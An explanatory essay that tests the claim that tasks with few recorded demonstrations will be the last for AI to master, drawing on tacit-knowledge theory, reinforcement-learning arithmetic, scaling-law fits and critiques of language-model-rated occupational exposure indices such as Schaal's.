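# Does a Lack of Recorded Demonstrations Predict Which Jobs AI Masters Last?

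## What does the claim say, and what counts as a recorded demonstration?

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems learned much of what they can do from people's writing, computer code, pictures and videos. Some kinds of work leave many such records, and others leave almost none. According to one popular forecasting rule (the "scarcity rule" for short), the fewer recorded demonstrations a task has, the later AI will master it. A recorded demonstration is a stored record of the steps someone took to perform a task.

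Programming and plumbing sit near opposite ends of the scale. Programmers commonly keep their work on GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, as a series of commits. A commit is a saved version of someone's changes to a project, as the United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO, explained in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026). Anyone can therefore follow a public project's growth change by change. A plumber who replaces a corroded valve leaves a dry floor and an invoice, but no record of how the plumber held the wrench or what the pipe felt like just before the thread gave. To collect such records, one AI lab offers free plumbing, heating and electrical work in three cities, and wearable sensors film the jobs as training material for robots, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

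Salary negotiators leave as little record of their work as plumbers do, though for a different reason. Their conversations would be easy to transcribe, but the participants don't want them recorded.

### Stating the rule so that it could fail

The scarcity rule is hard to refute when stated loosely, because almost any job that AI does badly lacks some sort of data. A more precise version compares two rankings of the same tasks. The first orders them by how many recorded demonstrations AI developers could have trained on at some starting date. The second orders them by when AI mastered them, with the tasks it has yet to master at the end. If the rule is right, the two rankings should match, with the most-recorded tasks mastered first.

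A perfect match is unlikely, so the test needs a score. With m tasks there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a pair supports the scarcity rule if AI mastered the better-recorded task first. Pairs in which AI has mastered neither task don't count yet. Ten tasks make 45 pairs. If 40 of them supported the rule, it would fit well, but 22 or 23 would be no better than chance. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that support the rule minus the number that contradict it, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and 40 supporting pairs against 5 contradicting ones give about 0.78.

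The starting date matters because developers pay for recordings of tasks they have already decided to automate, and once AI can do a task, it produces records of its own. On GitHub, AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (requests to merge a set of changes into a project) in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, as EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Someone who counted programming records in late 2026 would therefore mistake some effects of AI's mastery for its cause.

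Access matters too, because developers can't train a model on recordings they can't obtain. Programming is the leading example for the scarcity rule, but even there most of the work is private. In 2025, 63% of GitHub's 630 million repositories (project folders) were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones, according to a summary of GitHub's figures by the Linux news site It's FOSS.

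### Tasks, jobs and mastery

The ranking covers tasks, though most people who ask about it care about jobs. Economists treat work as made up of tasks, and a job may contain dozens or hundreds of them, depending on how finely they are divided. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a National Academies report to American policymakers, adds that a job's mix of tasks changes while its title stays the same. Before office computers, secretaries answered phones, took shorthand, filed and typed. Today's secretaries still type, but they also handle expense accounts and plan events.

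The usual list of tasks comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* contain 18,838 entries, each for exactly one occupation. The 2020 release had statements for 923 occupations, or about twenty tasks each. A task is core if at least 67% of workers in the occupation call it relevant and its average importance rating is 3 or more; the rest are supplemental. Economists use this list to build indices of whole occupations. The entries only describe work, so a long entry for plumbers adds no recorded demonstrations of plumbing.

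It seems fair to say that AI has mastered a job once it has mastered the core tasks. One core task that is hard for AI to master can then keep it from mastering the job, even if the other nineteen tasks are thoroughly recorded, and an average over all twenty would hide this.

Mastery means doing a task at least as well as a competent professional, whether or not anyone has deployed the system. Adoption is employers' use of AI for the task, which also depends on price, law and habit. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, not a measure of jobs lost. For example, in 2017 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, and gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation a probability of 97% or more each. The National Academies committee later found that employment in that group of occupations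 had grown by 19% in seven years. This is good evidence against reading exposure as a forecast of layoffs, but much weaker evidence about whether software can do accounting and bookkeeping, which is the sort of question the scarcity rule addresses.

### Descriptions, products and records of steps

Suppose an analyst spends an afternoon in Excel building a financial model to value a company. A screen recording of that work is a recorded demonstration. It might show the analyst trying a growth rate of 8%, seeing an absurd valuation, going back to the company's accounts and settling on 5%. The finished workbook doesn't count because it shows only the result, nor does a textbook chapter that describes how to build such models in general.

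A learner can work out much of the method from the workbook's formulas, but the workbook doesn't show the order of the work or the mistakes the analyst caught along the way. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses the same example of a developer who may have plenty of finished financial models but no data on how they were built. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury.

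Other work is harder to classify. A series of code commits records snapshots of a programmer's work but usually omits the hours of reading and failed attempts between them, so it is a demonstration with most of the steps missing. In customer support by text chat, the steps are the messages themselves, so a saved chat log is close to a complete demonstration, and companies routinely save these logs.

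### Why a recording may be missing

People often explain missing records by saying that a skill is tacit. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, unlike codified knowledge, which is written down in textbooks, manuals or rules. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives cycling and swimming as examples. A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or have the wrong idea, and still ride well.

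Tacit knowledge can be recorded, and Polanyi never thought otherwise. He accepted that motion studies, which break a worker's movements into parts, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He doubted that they could ever be complete, because a learner who has all the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together. One of his best examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. The film had recorded something in Gold's walk that Fuchs would have struggled to describe in writing.

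Tacitness explains why written instructions are missing, but not why recordings are. Often there is no recording because nobody has filmed the work, and that starts to change when someone hands out cameras. In the textile town of Karur in southern India, men have been giving factory workers GoPros and smart glasses to film their own hands for robot training, as NPR reported in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). One worker, who packs aprons, told NPR that nobody had explained to her what the camera was for.

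Confidentiality is harder to fix. The recording may well exist, in a hospital's archive or a bank's call logs, but the owner refuses to share it. Forethought notes that the winning sales pitch for AI in business is currently "we will never train on your data". Rarity is a separate problem. A driver may have a tyre burst at speed once in a career, and cameras in a thousand cars could run for months without recording one.

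These reasons don't always apply to the same tasks. Much of a surgeon's skill is tacit, but a camera above the operating table can film the operation. Salary negotiations take place in private, although many books explain how to conduct them. Someone who ranked tasks by tacitness would therefore expect AI to master surgery late and salary negotiation early. Ranking them by available recordings could easily give the opposite order, once hospitals had filmed enough operations and agreed to release the footage.

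Some accounts of tacit knowledge group secrets with skills that are hard to put into words. An EBSCO reference entry that draws on the sociologist Harry Collins lists secrets, such as the ingredients of a family recipe, alongside bodily skills like driving. For forecasting, it is better to keep secrets separate, because a cook could write down a secret recipe, while a cyclist could not write down how to balance.

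### A shortage of coverage

"Not enough data" can mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage, a division that Forethought credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. In plumbing, a shortage of quantity means that a developer has film of plumbers fitting taps and needs more of the same. A shortage of quality means that the film shows apprentices, and the developer needs film of master plumbers doing the same jobs. A shortage of coverage means that the skill is missing from the data, because the developer has no film of plumbing at all, or has film of taps but none of boilers.

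The scarcity rule says that AI should master last the tasks its training data barely cover, and counting recordings is a way to find those tasks. The difference between no recordings and a few thousand should matter much more than the difference between ten million and twenty million. How many are enough depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent at something new. A test of the rule should therefore include many tasks with few or no recordings, since the rule's main predictions are about those tasks.

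### From Polanyi's paradox to the data argument

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," a point about human knowledge, and scientific knowledge in particular. The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A conventional computer program follows rules that a programmer has spelled out. Autor argued that tasks such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph had resisted computers because people cannot spell out the rules for doing them. He called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

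Autor saw two ways to automate work whose rules people can't explain. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until a machine needed little judgement, as they do in factories. Or they could use machine learning to infer the unspoken rules from examples of people at work, though he found the results uneven at the time. The scarcity rule comes from this second approach. If a machine can learn a skill from examples, whether those examples exist matters much more than whether anyone can explain the skill.

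By 2025 a blunt version of this argument had reached a general audience. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others*, an article from August of that year, calls the belief that complexity sets the pace of adoption "completely wrong" and says the pace depends on data instead. Its main example is driving. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself along a motorway at 96 km/h, decades before ChatGPT, yet AI became more reliable at writing code than at driving. The article's explanation is that code is all over the internet, while some kinds of accident are too rare to train on. The comparison is suggestive but isn't enough to establish the argument, because Moravec's paradox, the old observation that reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement, also predicts that AI would master coding before driving.

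The article also doesn't distinguish between the different reasons for missing records. In healthcare, records are missing mostly because of confidentiality and scattered files, and the author reports that less than 10% of surgical datasets are public. Construction firms barely keep digital records. A change in privacy rules might help with surgery but would do nothing for bricklaying, so a forecaster would want to know why the records are missing.

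The article's adoption figures are its weakest part. It says industries with plenty of good data "could have AI adoption rates around 60-70%", while those without "might struggle with less than 25%". It gives no source for either figure, and the hedges leave it unclear whether they are measurements or guesses. Even if they were solid, adoption rates would not show what AI can do. The article's count of public GitHub repositories, "at least 28 million", also looks out of date, since GitHub's own 2025 figures imply nearly 400 million. The Forum attached a note saying that the views were the author's alone, but Fox Business, in *These jobs are staying safe amid the AI boom, experts say*, later reported them as what "the WEF said".

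## Why would a model need recordings of a task in order to learn it?

The scarcity rule is based on how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely next time. The model can learn arithmetic this way without anyone setting out to teach it, because arithmetic helps it predict what follows "17 + 25 =".

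What the model learns depends on what the text contains. A page of algebra worked out line by line is a recorded demonstration, so guessing the next line means doing the next step. The model can guess the next sentence in a magazine profile of a mathematician without doing any mathematics.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it often won't complete a whole job. Developers therefore fine-tune it on expert examples. An accountant might write out every step of matching a company's books to its bank statements, and the developer trains the model to predict those steps, much as it was earlier trained to predict web pages.

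The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a verifier, such as a set of software tests, automatically checks whether each attempt succeeded. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, and with enough practice the model may outdo the experts whose examples it started from.

### The starting chance

A model can't start learning by trial and error without an occasional success. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. With a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts give only about a 1% chance, and the model would need roughly 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

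Developers rarely allow that many attempts. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the usual number at hundreds to thousands per task for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If they all fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from, and the computing time is wasted.

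Demonstrations raise the model's starting chance of success, and on long tasks they can raise it greatly. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 56% of the time. Its chance of getting all twenty right is about 1 in 100,000. If fine-tuning on expert examples lifts its success rate on each step to 79%, its chance of completing the whole task rises to about 1 in 100. A moderate improvement at each step thus makes the model about a thousand times more likely to finish. This is one reason the first few thousand recordings should matter so much.

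The calculation assumes a verifier that only marks the finished job. If software can mark each step separately, the model gets useful feedback from its first attempt. A developer can also start with easier versions of the task, or use examples the model generates itself. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model trained on its own worked solutions to maths problems before reinforcement learning did better afterwards than a model that skipped this step. So a model needs some way to reach its first successes, and recorded demonstrations are the most dependable one a developer can provide.

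### Patel's case that data did the work

Patel thinks this explains most of recent AI progress. He argues that companies have given their models more and better data, and that it isn't clear the models have become much better at learning from a given amount. He considers reinforcement learning a way of making data too, because developers use computing power to find attempts that pass the verifier and then train the model to predict them. This works only if the model already has some chance of passing, so companies still pay for human examples in every field they care about. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Some of the job advertisements he cites are for specialists who turn old files into polished Word documents.

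Patel also points out how quickly competitors catch up. The research group Epoch AI found that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks this is because a competitor can copy data by questioning a public model, but can't copy training tricks that way. This is weak evidence. A competitor that trains on another model's answers benefits from whatever made those answers good, so it would catch up quickly whether the gains came from data or better algorithms.

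His comparison with people is more persuasive. At about 2,000 words an hour, someone who is awake for fifteen hours a day hears or reads around 200 million words by adulthood. Patel says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a childhood's worth of words, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. His phrase "close to a million fold" therefore fits the top of his own range, and 50,000 is the safer number. (A token is a bit shorter than a word, but that hardly matters on this scale.)

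People also learn from what they see and touch, and Patel estimates that a child takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens when the senses are included. If that means 10 to 200 billion, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 50 and 20,000. He counters that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes.

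The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagrees, arguing that most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with a blank network. One of the best pieces of evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize familiar things such as ladders and monsters. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the altered one. By the same reasoning, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is also drawing on nearly two decades of earlier learning.

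The AI researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed in the comments. He accepted that the teenager has a head start, but said that no known algorithm could learn to drive a real car in thirty hours, even after the equivalent of eighteen years spent exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books. The essay's writer agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes seems to be right. Prior experience explains much of the human advantage, but people also make better use of their experience than machines do.

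Patel may still be too pessimistic about how far sample efficiency can improve. Text has been cheap, so companies have had little reason to economise on it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when data are fixed and computing power is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a childhood. Models trained with standard methods eventually overfitted, memorising their training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. The researchers fixed much of this by penalising large parameters thirty times more strongly than usual, and they also averaged the predictions of several models. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match the result, and 17.5 times as much on mathematical text.

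### How much data can a bigger model save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same quality, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at about 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. It is natural to hope that simply building bigger models would close the gap. He answers with the best-known formula for how models improve with size, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built with it:

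L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^0.34 is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^0.28 is the loss added by limited data.

The derivation assumes that a developer has split a fixed compute budget optimally between model size N and data D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a 1% larger model means 1% less data. At the optimal split, this trade neither helps nor hurts, which requires 0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28. The size penalty, A/N^0.34, is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data penalty, B/D^0.28, and they sum to about 1.82 times the data penalty.

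If the developer has unlimited parameters, the size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returns to where it started. Cutting the data by a factor s multiplies the data penalty by s^0.28, and setting s^0.28 = 1.82 gives s of about 8.5. In general, s = (1 + β/α)^(1/β), where α is the exponent for size and β is the exponent for data. The result does not depend on the constants A, B and E.

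Patel rounds the answer to 10. An 8.5-fold saving would turn a gap of 50,000 into one of nearly 6,000.

Researchers have since revised the 2022 fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents lower the saving to 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that ambiguities in the reported model sizes, some as large as 15.2%, did not meaningfully affect the main estimates. For models trained on computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gives exponents that imply a saving of about 5.

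Another revision changes the formula itself. The Chinchilla law adds the two penalties separately, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found instead that increasing size and data together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power k, which they estimated at between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main sets of runs, and their version predicted larger runs more accurately. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project that builds open language models, reports a k of about 0.41 on separate training runs. Its new formula also predicted the loss of a larger, held-out model with about a third of the old formula's error.

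The power k doesn't affect the saving, because two equal sums stay equal when raised to the same power. The exponents inside the brackets do change, however, and they mostly make the saving smaller.

| Fit | α (size) | β (data) | Data saving from unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original law | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
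| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.298 | 5.0 times |
| Videau and colleagues, another team's runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 0.491 | 0.350 | 4.7 times |

Fitting the old formula to the runs in the last three rows gives savings of 8 to 14 times, so Patel's rough figure of 10 was reasonable for the law he used.

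The derivation also assumes that the developer split the training budget well between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often deliberately train a small model on far more data than is optimal under the scaling law, because a small model is cheap to run. Such a model has more to gain from extra size. With the corrected 2024 constants, a model of unlimited size could in principle match one with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens using about 1/33 of the data.

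Unlimited size is a generous assumption, though. Bryant and Liu (2026) argue in *Practical Scaling Laws* that, with a fixed amount of data, models beyond a certain size overfit and get worse, however long they train. The stronger penalties that Kim and colleagues used would raise that limit. But even multiplying the 33-fold saving by Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving, which counts some of the same gain twice, would only shrink a 50,000-fold gap to about 300-fold. Patel seems right that bigger models of the current kind won't learn from as little text as people do.

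That conclusion is about the average quality of a model's predictions across all kinds of text. The scarcity rule depends on how many examples of one particular job an already trained model needs. Patel thinks models need too many here as well, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. His case is weaker on this point because, as the LessWrong essay points out, a good model can correctly use an unfamiliar API (a set of commands that lets one program use another) after reading its documentation, without having seen any demonstrations of it.

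### Writing about a task and records of it

The documentation example is awkward for the scarcity rule, because documentation is only a description. Tom Reed argues in his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) that descriptions usually aren't enough. For most jobs, he says, the internet holds commentary and advice but no record of the steps. Training a model on that is like training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help much, because a learner still needs some examples to learn from.

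Coding is Reed's main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to code would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now.

His example of the problem is Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, writes well about Dominion but, according to Reed, isn't great at playing it. He gives no scores, so this is only an anecdote, but it makes sense that a description would be enough for an API and not for Dominion. The documentation lists every command and what it does, and the model already knows how to write code that calls commands. Dominion advice might include getting rid of weak cards early. As Polanyi would have expected, it leaves out how to judge whether to get rid of a particular card on a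 particular turn against a particular opponent.

So a model should be able to learn a task from a description when the description spells out every step and the model can already perform each one. By this standard, filling in a routine tax form resembles using an API, while negotiating a salary is closer to playing Dominion.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this pattern. Models practised looking things up in textbooks while they worked on mathematical proofs. When the researchers then tested the models on other kinds of task, scores rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a test of finding information and 2.3 points on a test of learning from supplied material. Every version that had gone through reinforcement learning did worse than the original model at carrying out procedures. The decline may be a side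 effect of so much practice on proofs, so this is only a hint that a model can get better at using a textbook without getting better at following a procedure.

Some records fall between a description and a full demonstration. A video of someone playing a computer game shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The LessWrong essay describes Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned from 2,500 hours of Minecraft video. With the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours, it could still predict most of what a fully labelled version could about the effects of its actions. If the same holds elsewhere, many incomplete recordings and a small number of complete ones could be nearly as good as many complete ones.

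Reed's analogy also leaves out that AlphaZero learned by playing itself, not from human games or commentary. It could do this because a computer can apply the rules of chess and tell who has won. Strategy advice could help a model that can practise like this, even if the advice is no substitute for skill. A model that has read about Dominion will at least make sensible moves and win occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those wins. Reed's argument is strongest for work that offers neither recordings nor anywhere to practise.

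### How far does practice carry over?

If practice on one task improved a model at many others, the model could get better at a task with no recordings by practicing other tasks. Reed doubts that this happens much. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, has described each one as about a week of an engineer's work to fix a single failing in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would have shown broader benefits by now if there were any. But the way companies train models doesn't settle the matter, because a company might train directly on a valuable task even if other training would have helped somewhat.

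Experimental results are more mixed. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), researchers trained a model on four types of chore in a simulated household, including heating and cleaning objects, then tested it on two types it had never practised. It succeeded at cooling objects 58.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a model that had only received instructions, and at chores involving two objects 36.0% of the time, compared with 21.2%. The model had clearly learned something general about chores, though cooling an object is a lot like heating one. A training method that encouraged the model to explore across several attempts raised both results further.

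The benefits shrink as the new task gets less similar. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that models that practised only on maths and science problems did much worse at general conversation and writing than models that also practised on general requests. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data*, the worked maths solutions that helped with maths helped only a little elsewhere. They added less than 2 points on a coding test after further practice on code, and about 4 points on murder-mystery puzzles, where the better of the two models scored 57.36%, against 53.15% without them.

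Practice on some tasks seems to help a model with others because reinforcement learning strengthens some reasoning skills that many tasks share. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identifies patterns of activity inside trained models that seem to account for this carryover. Switching these patterns off lowered scores by about 24 points on a logic test and by 12 to 18 points on questions about everyday physics, though neither test had been used to find the patterns. Strengthening the same patterns in a model that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning raised its scores by 23 and 28 points. The effect on ordinary questions is probably smaller, because the researchers measured it on questions they had selected as depending on generalisation.

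A forecaster who applies the scarcity rule should therefore count recordings of similar tasks as well as recordings of the task itself. Counting only recordings of the task itself would have ranked cooling last among household chores, because the model had no practice at it, and the forecast would have been too pessimistic by about 15 points. The same method would have been more accurate for writing, which gained little from extensive practice at maths.

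## How can we measure how well an occupation is recorded?

To test the scarcity rule across the whole economy, a forecaster would need to know how many recorded demonstrations each task has. O*NET doesn't include that number. Economists have instead rated each of its roughly 19,000 task statements, usually on how much AI could help with the task. People used to do the rating, but now language models do most of it.

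### Ratings by people

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a checklist in *Science* for judging whether a task suits machine learning. It had 21 criteria, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell worked. One comes close to the scarcity rule. It requires that large digital data sets of input-output pairs exist or can be created, according to a 2018 summary by the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger.

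An input-output pair might be a loan application and a note of whether the borrower defaulted. This pair isn't a recorded demonstration, because it leaves out how the loan officer reached a decision. The clause about creating data also makes the criterion much looser than the scarcity rule, since almost any task meets it if someone will pay for the data.

Researchers later turned the checklist into a 23-item questionnaire, which crowd workers applied to O*NET's work activities, according to Epoch AI's review of such methods. Morticians scored among the most suitable occupations for machine learning and archaeologists among the least, which is hard to explain by the amount of data each occupation leaves behind. The review also found that the AI-focused measures of that period barely correlated with each other. The strongest correlation was between this questionnaire and an index that linked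 AI test results to the abilities each job requires, but one explained only 8% of the variance in the other.

### Ratings by language models

Most recent work follows *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 O*NET tasks without lowering the quality. Both human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks, scoring each one 1 if a model alone is enough, ½ if the saving would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. About 15% of tasks qualified with a model alone, and between 47% and 56% qualified once extra software was counted.

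GPT-4's ratings mostly agreed with the human ones, partly because the researchers had tuned its prompt to match a sample of their own labels. The agreement still convinced many economists that a model could do the rating, and the 2023 scores are now widely used. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, still uses the GPT-4 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

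These scores estimate what AI can help with, which is close to what the scarcity rule is supposed to predict. Testing the rule also requires a separate score for how much data each task has.

### Schaal's index

Jacob Schaal, a researcher at the London School of Economics, seems to be the only person who has published one alongside a separate score for tacit knowledge. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, set out to measure how automatable tasks are in principle, whatever today's AI can do. He took four factors from an argument by the researcher Ege Erdil and had language models score every O*NET task on each of them, from 0 to 2, where 2 always means easiest to automate:

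- **Performance variance** is how much trained professionals differ at the task. Devising trading algorithms scores 2 because the best traders are far better than average ones. Drawing blood scores 0.
- **Data abundance** is how many digital examples of the task exist. Debugging software scores 2, and adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound scores 0.
- **Tacit knowledge** runs backwards, so that a task needing very little of it scores 2. Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet gets a 2, while inspecting a venue before an event gets a 0.
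- **Algorithmic efficiency gap** is the advantage that the human brain has over neural networks. Writing software documentation scores 2 because the advantage is small, and repairing household plumbing scores 0.

A task's score is the average of the four. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counted twice:

E = Σ w × (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 ÷ Σ w

The weight w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other, and the letters in brackets are the four factors. If an occupation has one core task that averages 1.5 and one non-core task that averages 0.5, its score is (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5)/3, or about 1.17. Without the double weight it would be 1.0.

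Schaal ran the exercise with three models (GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and averaged their answers. Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians came out as the most exposed. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, oil and gas roustabouts, and workers who repair furnace linings and other refractory materials. Among broad categories, management, STEM and the sciences ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked lowest.

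The index correlates at 0.72 with the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Schaal regards this as validation because he used a completely different prompt.

### Does the index measure data?

The 0.72 correlation is much weaker support than it looks because both sets of scores come from language models reading the same task statements, and the models may make the same mistakes. Neither set has been compared here with later outcomes. Other indices agree less closely. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.41 with the GPT-4 scores across 923 occupations.

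Models seem able to stand in for people who rate tasks with a rubric. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) had a model score how much of each task is producing a first draft rather than judging whether the draft is right. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the model's scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four people who rated the tasks blind. The model also predicted the average of the other raters better than any one person did. But the four people disagreed substantially, and a person's estimate of how much data exists for a task is still a guess.

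The prompt is another problem, because Schaal uses examples to explain each score to the models. His example of abundant data is debugging software, on the grounds that GitHub and programming forums hold billions of cases, and his example of work where the brain has a big advantage is plumbing. It isn't surprising that a model that has just read this rates programming as easy to automate and plumbing as hard. Schaal acknowledges the risk of anchoring for software engineering and points out that it isn't in his top five. That's a fair reply about the index as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the data scores to test the scarcity rule, because programming is the usual example of that rule.

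The definition of data abundance is also too broad because it treats descriptions of a task as equivalent to demonstrations. The models are prompted to consider text descriptions and documents as well as code and other records, and a task earns a 2 if it has plenty of tutorials and documentation. Salary negotiation might therefore score well because there are many books about it.

Schaal writes in the abstract that tacit knowledge rises with wages, but in the discussion he writes that it is the only factor negatively correlated with wages. These statements are consistent because the scale in the appendix prompt is reversed, so well-paid occupations, which need a lot of tacit knowledge, get low scores.

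A bigger problem is that the factor measures something closer to experience than to tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The models had to consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. A bicycle courier's balance is tacit in Polanyi's sense, but the job needs no seniority, so the courier's riding would probably score 2, for minimal tacit knowledge.

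Gemini returned usable ratings for only about 60% of tasks. Schaal kept occupations that at least two models had rated, so some scores average three models and others two. Gemini's ratings correlated 0.60 with o4-mini's and 0.71 with Claude's, while those two correlated 0.81 with each other. Gemini also rated nearly every job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed, from histology to forestry, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians ranked in the top five. Schaal flags them as a possible anomaly.

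Finally, the ratings may reflect what AI can already do rather than how much has been recorded. A fair test of the scarcity rule needs a count of recordings from before AI mastered the tasks, but Schaal's raters are 2025 models, trained on text that discusses at length what AI is good at. A model trained on text saying that AI writes excellent code may well rate coding data as plentiful for that reason. Ratings also change from one model to the next. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), older models gave tasks exposure scores about 0.1 lower on average than newer models did.

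The data scores also resemble ordinary exposure scores. In Schaal's regression, nine earlier measures of automation and exposure together account for 68% of the variation in data abundance across 681 occupations. This could be because data drives exposure, or because the models' answers all reflected a general estimate of how well AI does each job. We can't tell which from the index.

### Would evidence fix the ratings?

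Like Schaal's index, scores of occupations' exposure to AI are fragile. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used three newer models to apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high under the highest-scoring model as under the lowest, and the models agreed on as few as 57% of labels. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

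Raters can agree more on how occupations rank than on their absolute scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had models score 17,951 tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. The three raters' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. This is encouraging because the scarcity rule only compares rankings, but part of the agreement is automatic. The 43.9% of tasks that need a body all score zero, so any sensible rater would put occupations like dishwashing at the bottom. None of the eight things the models scored was the number of existing recordings.

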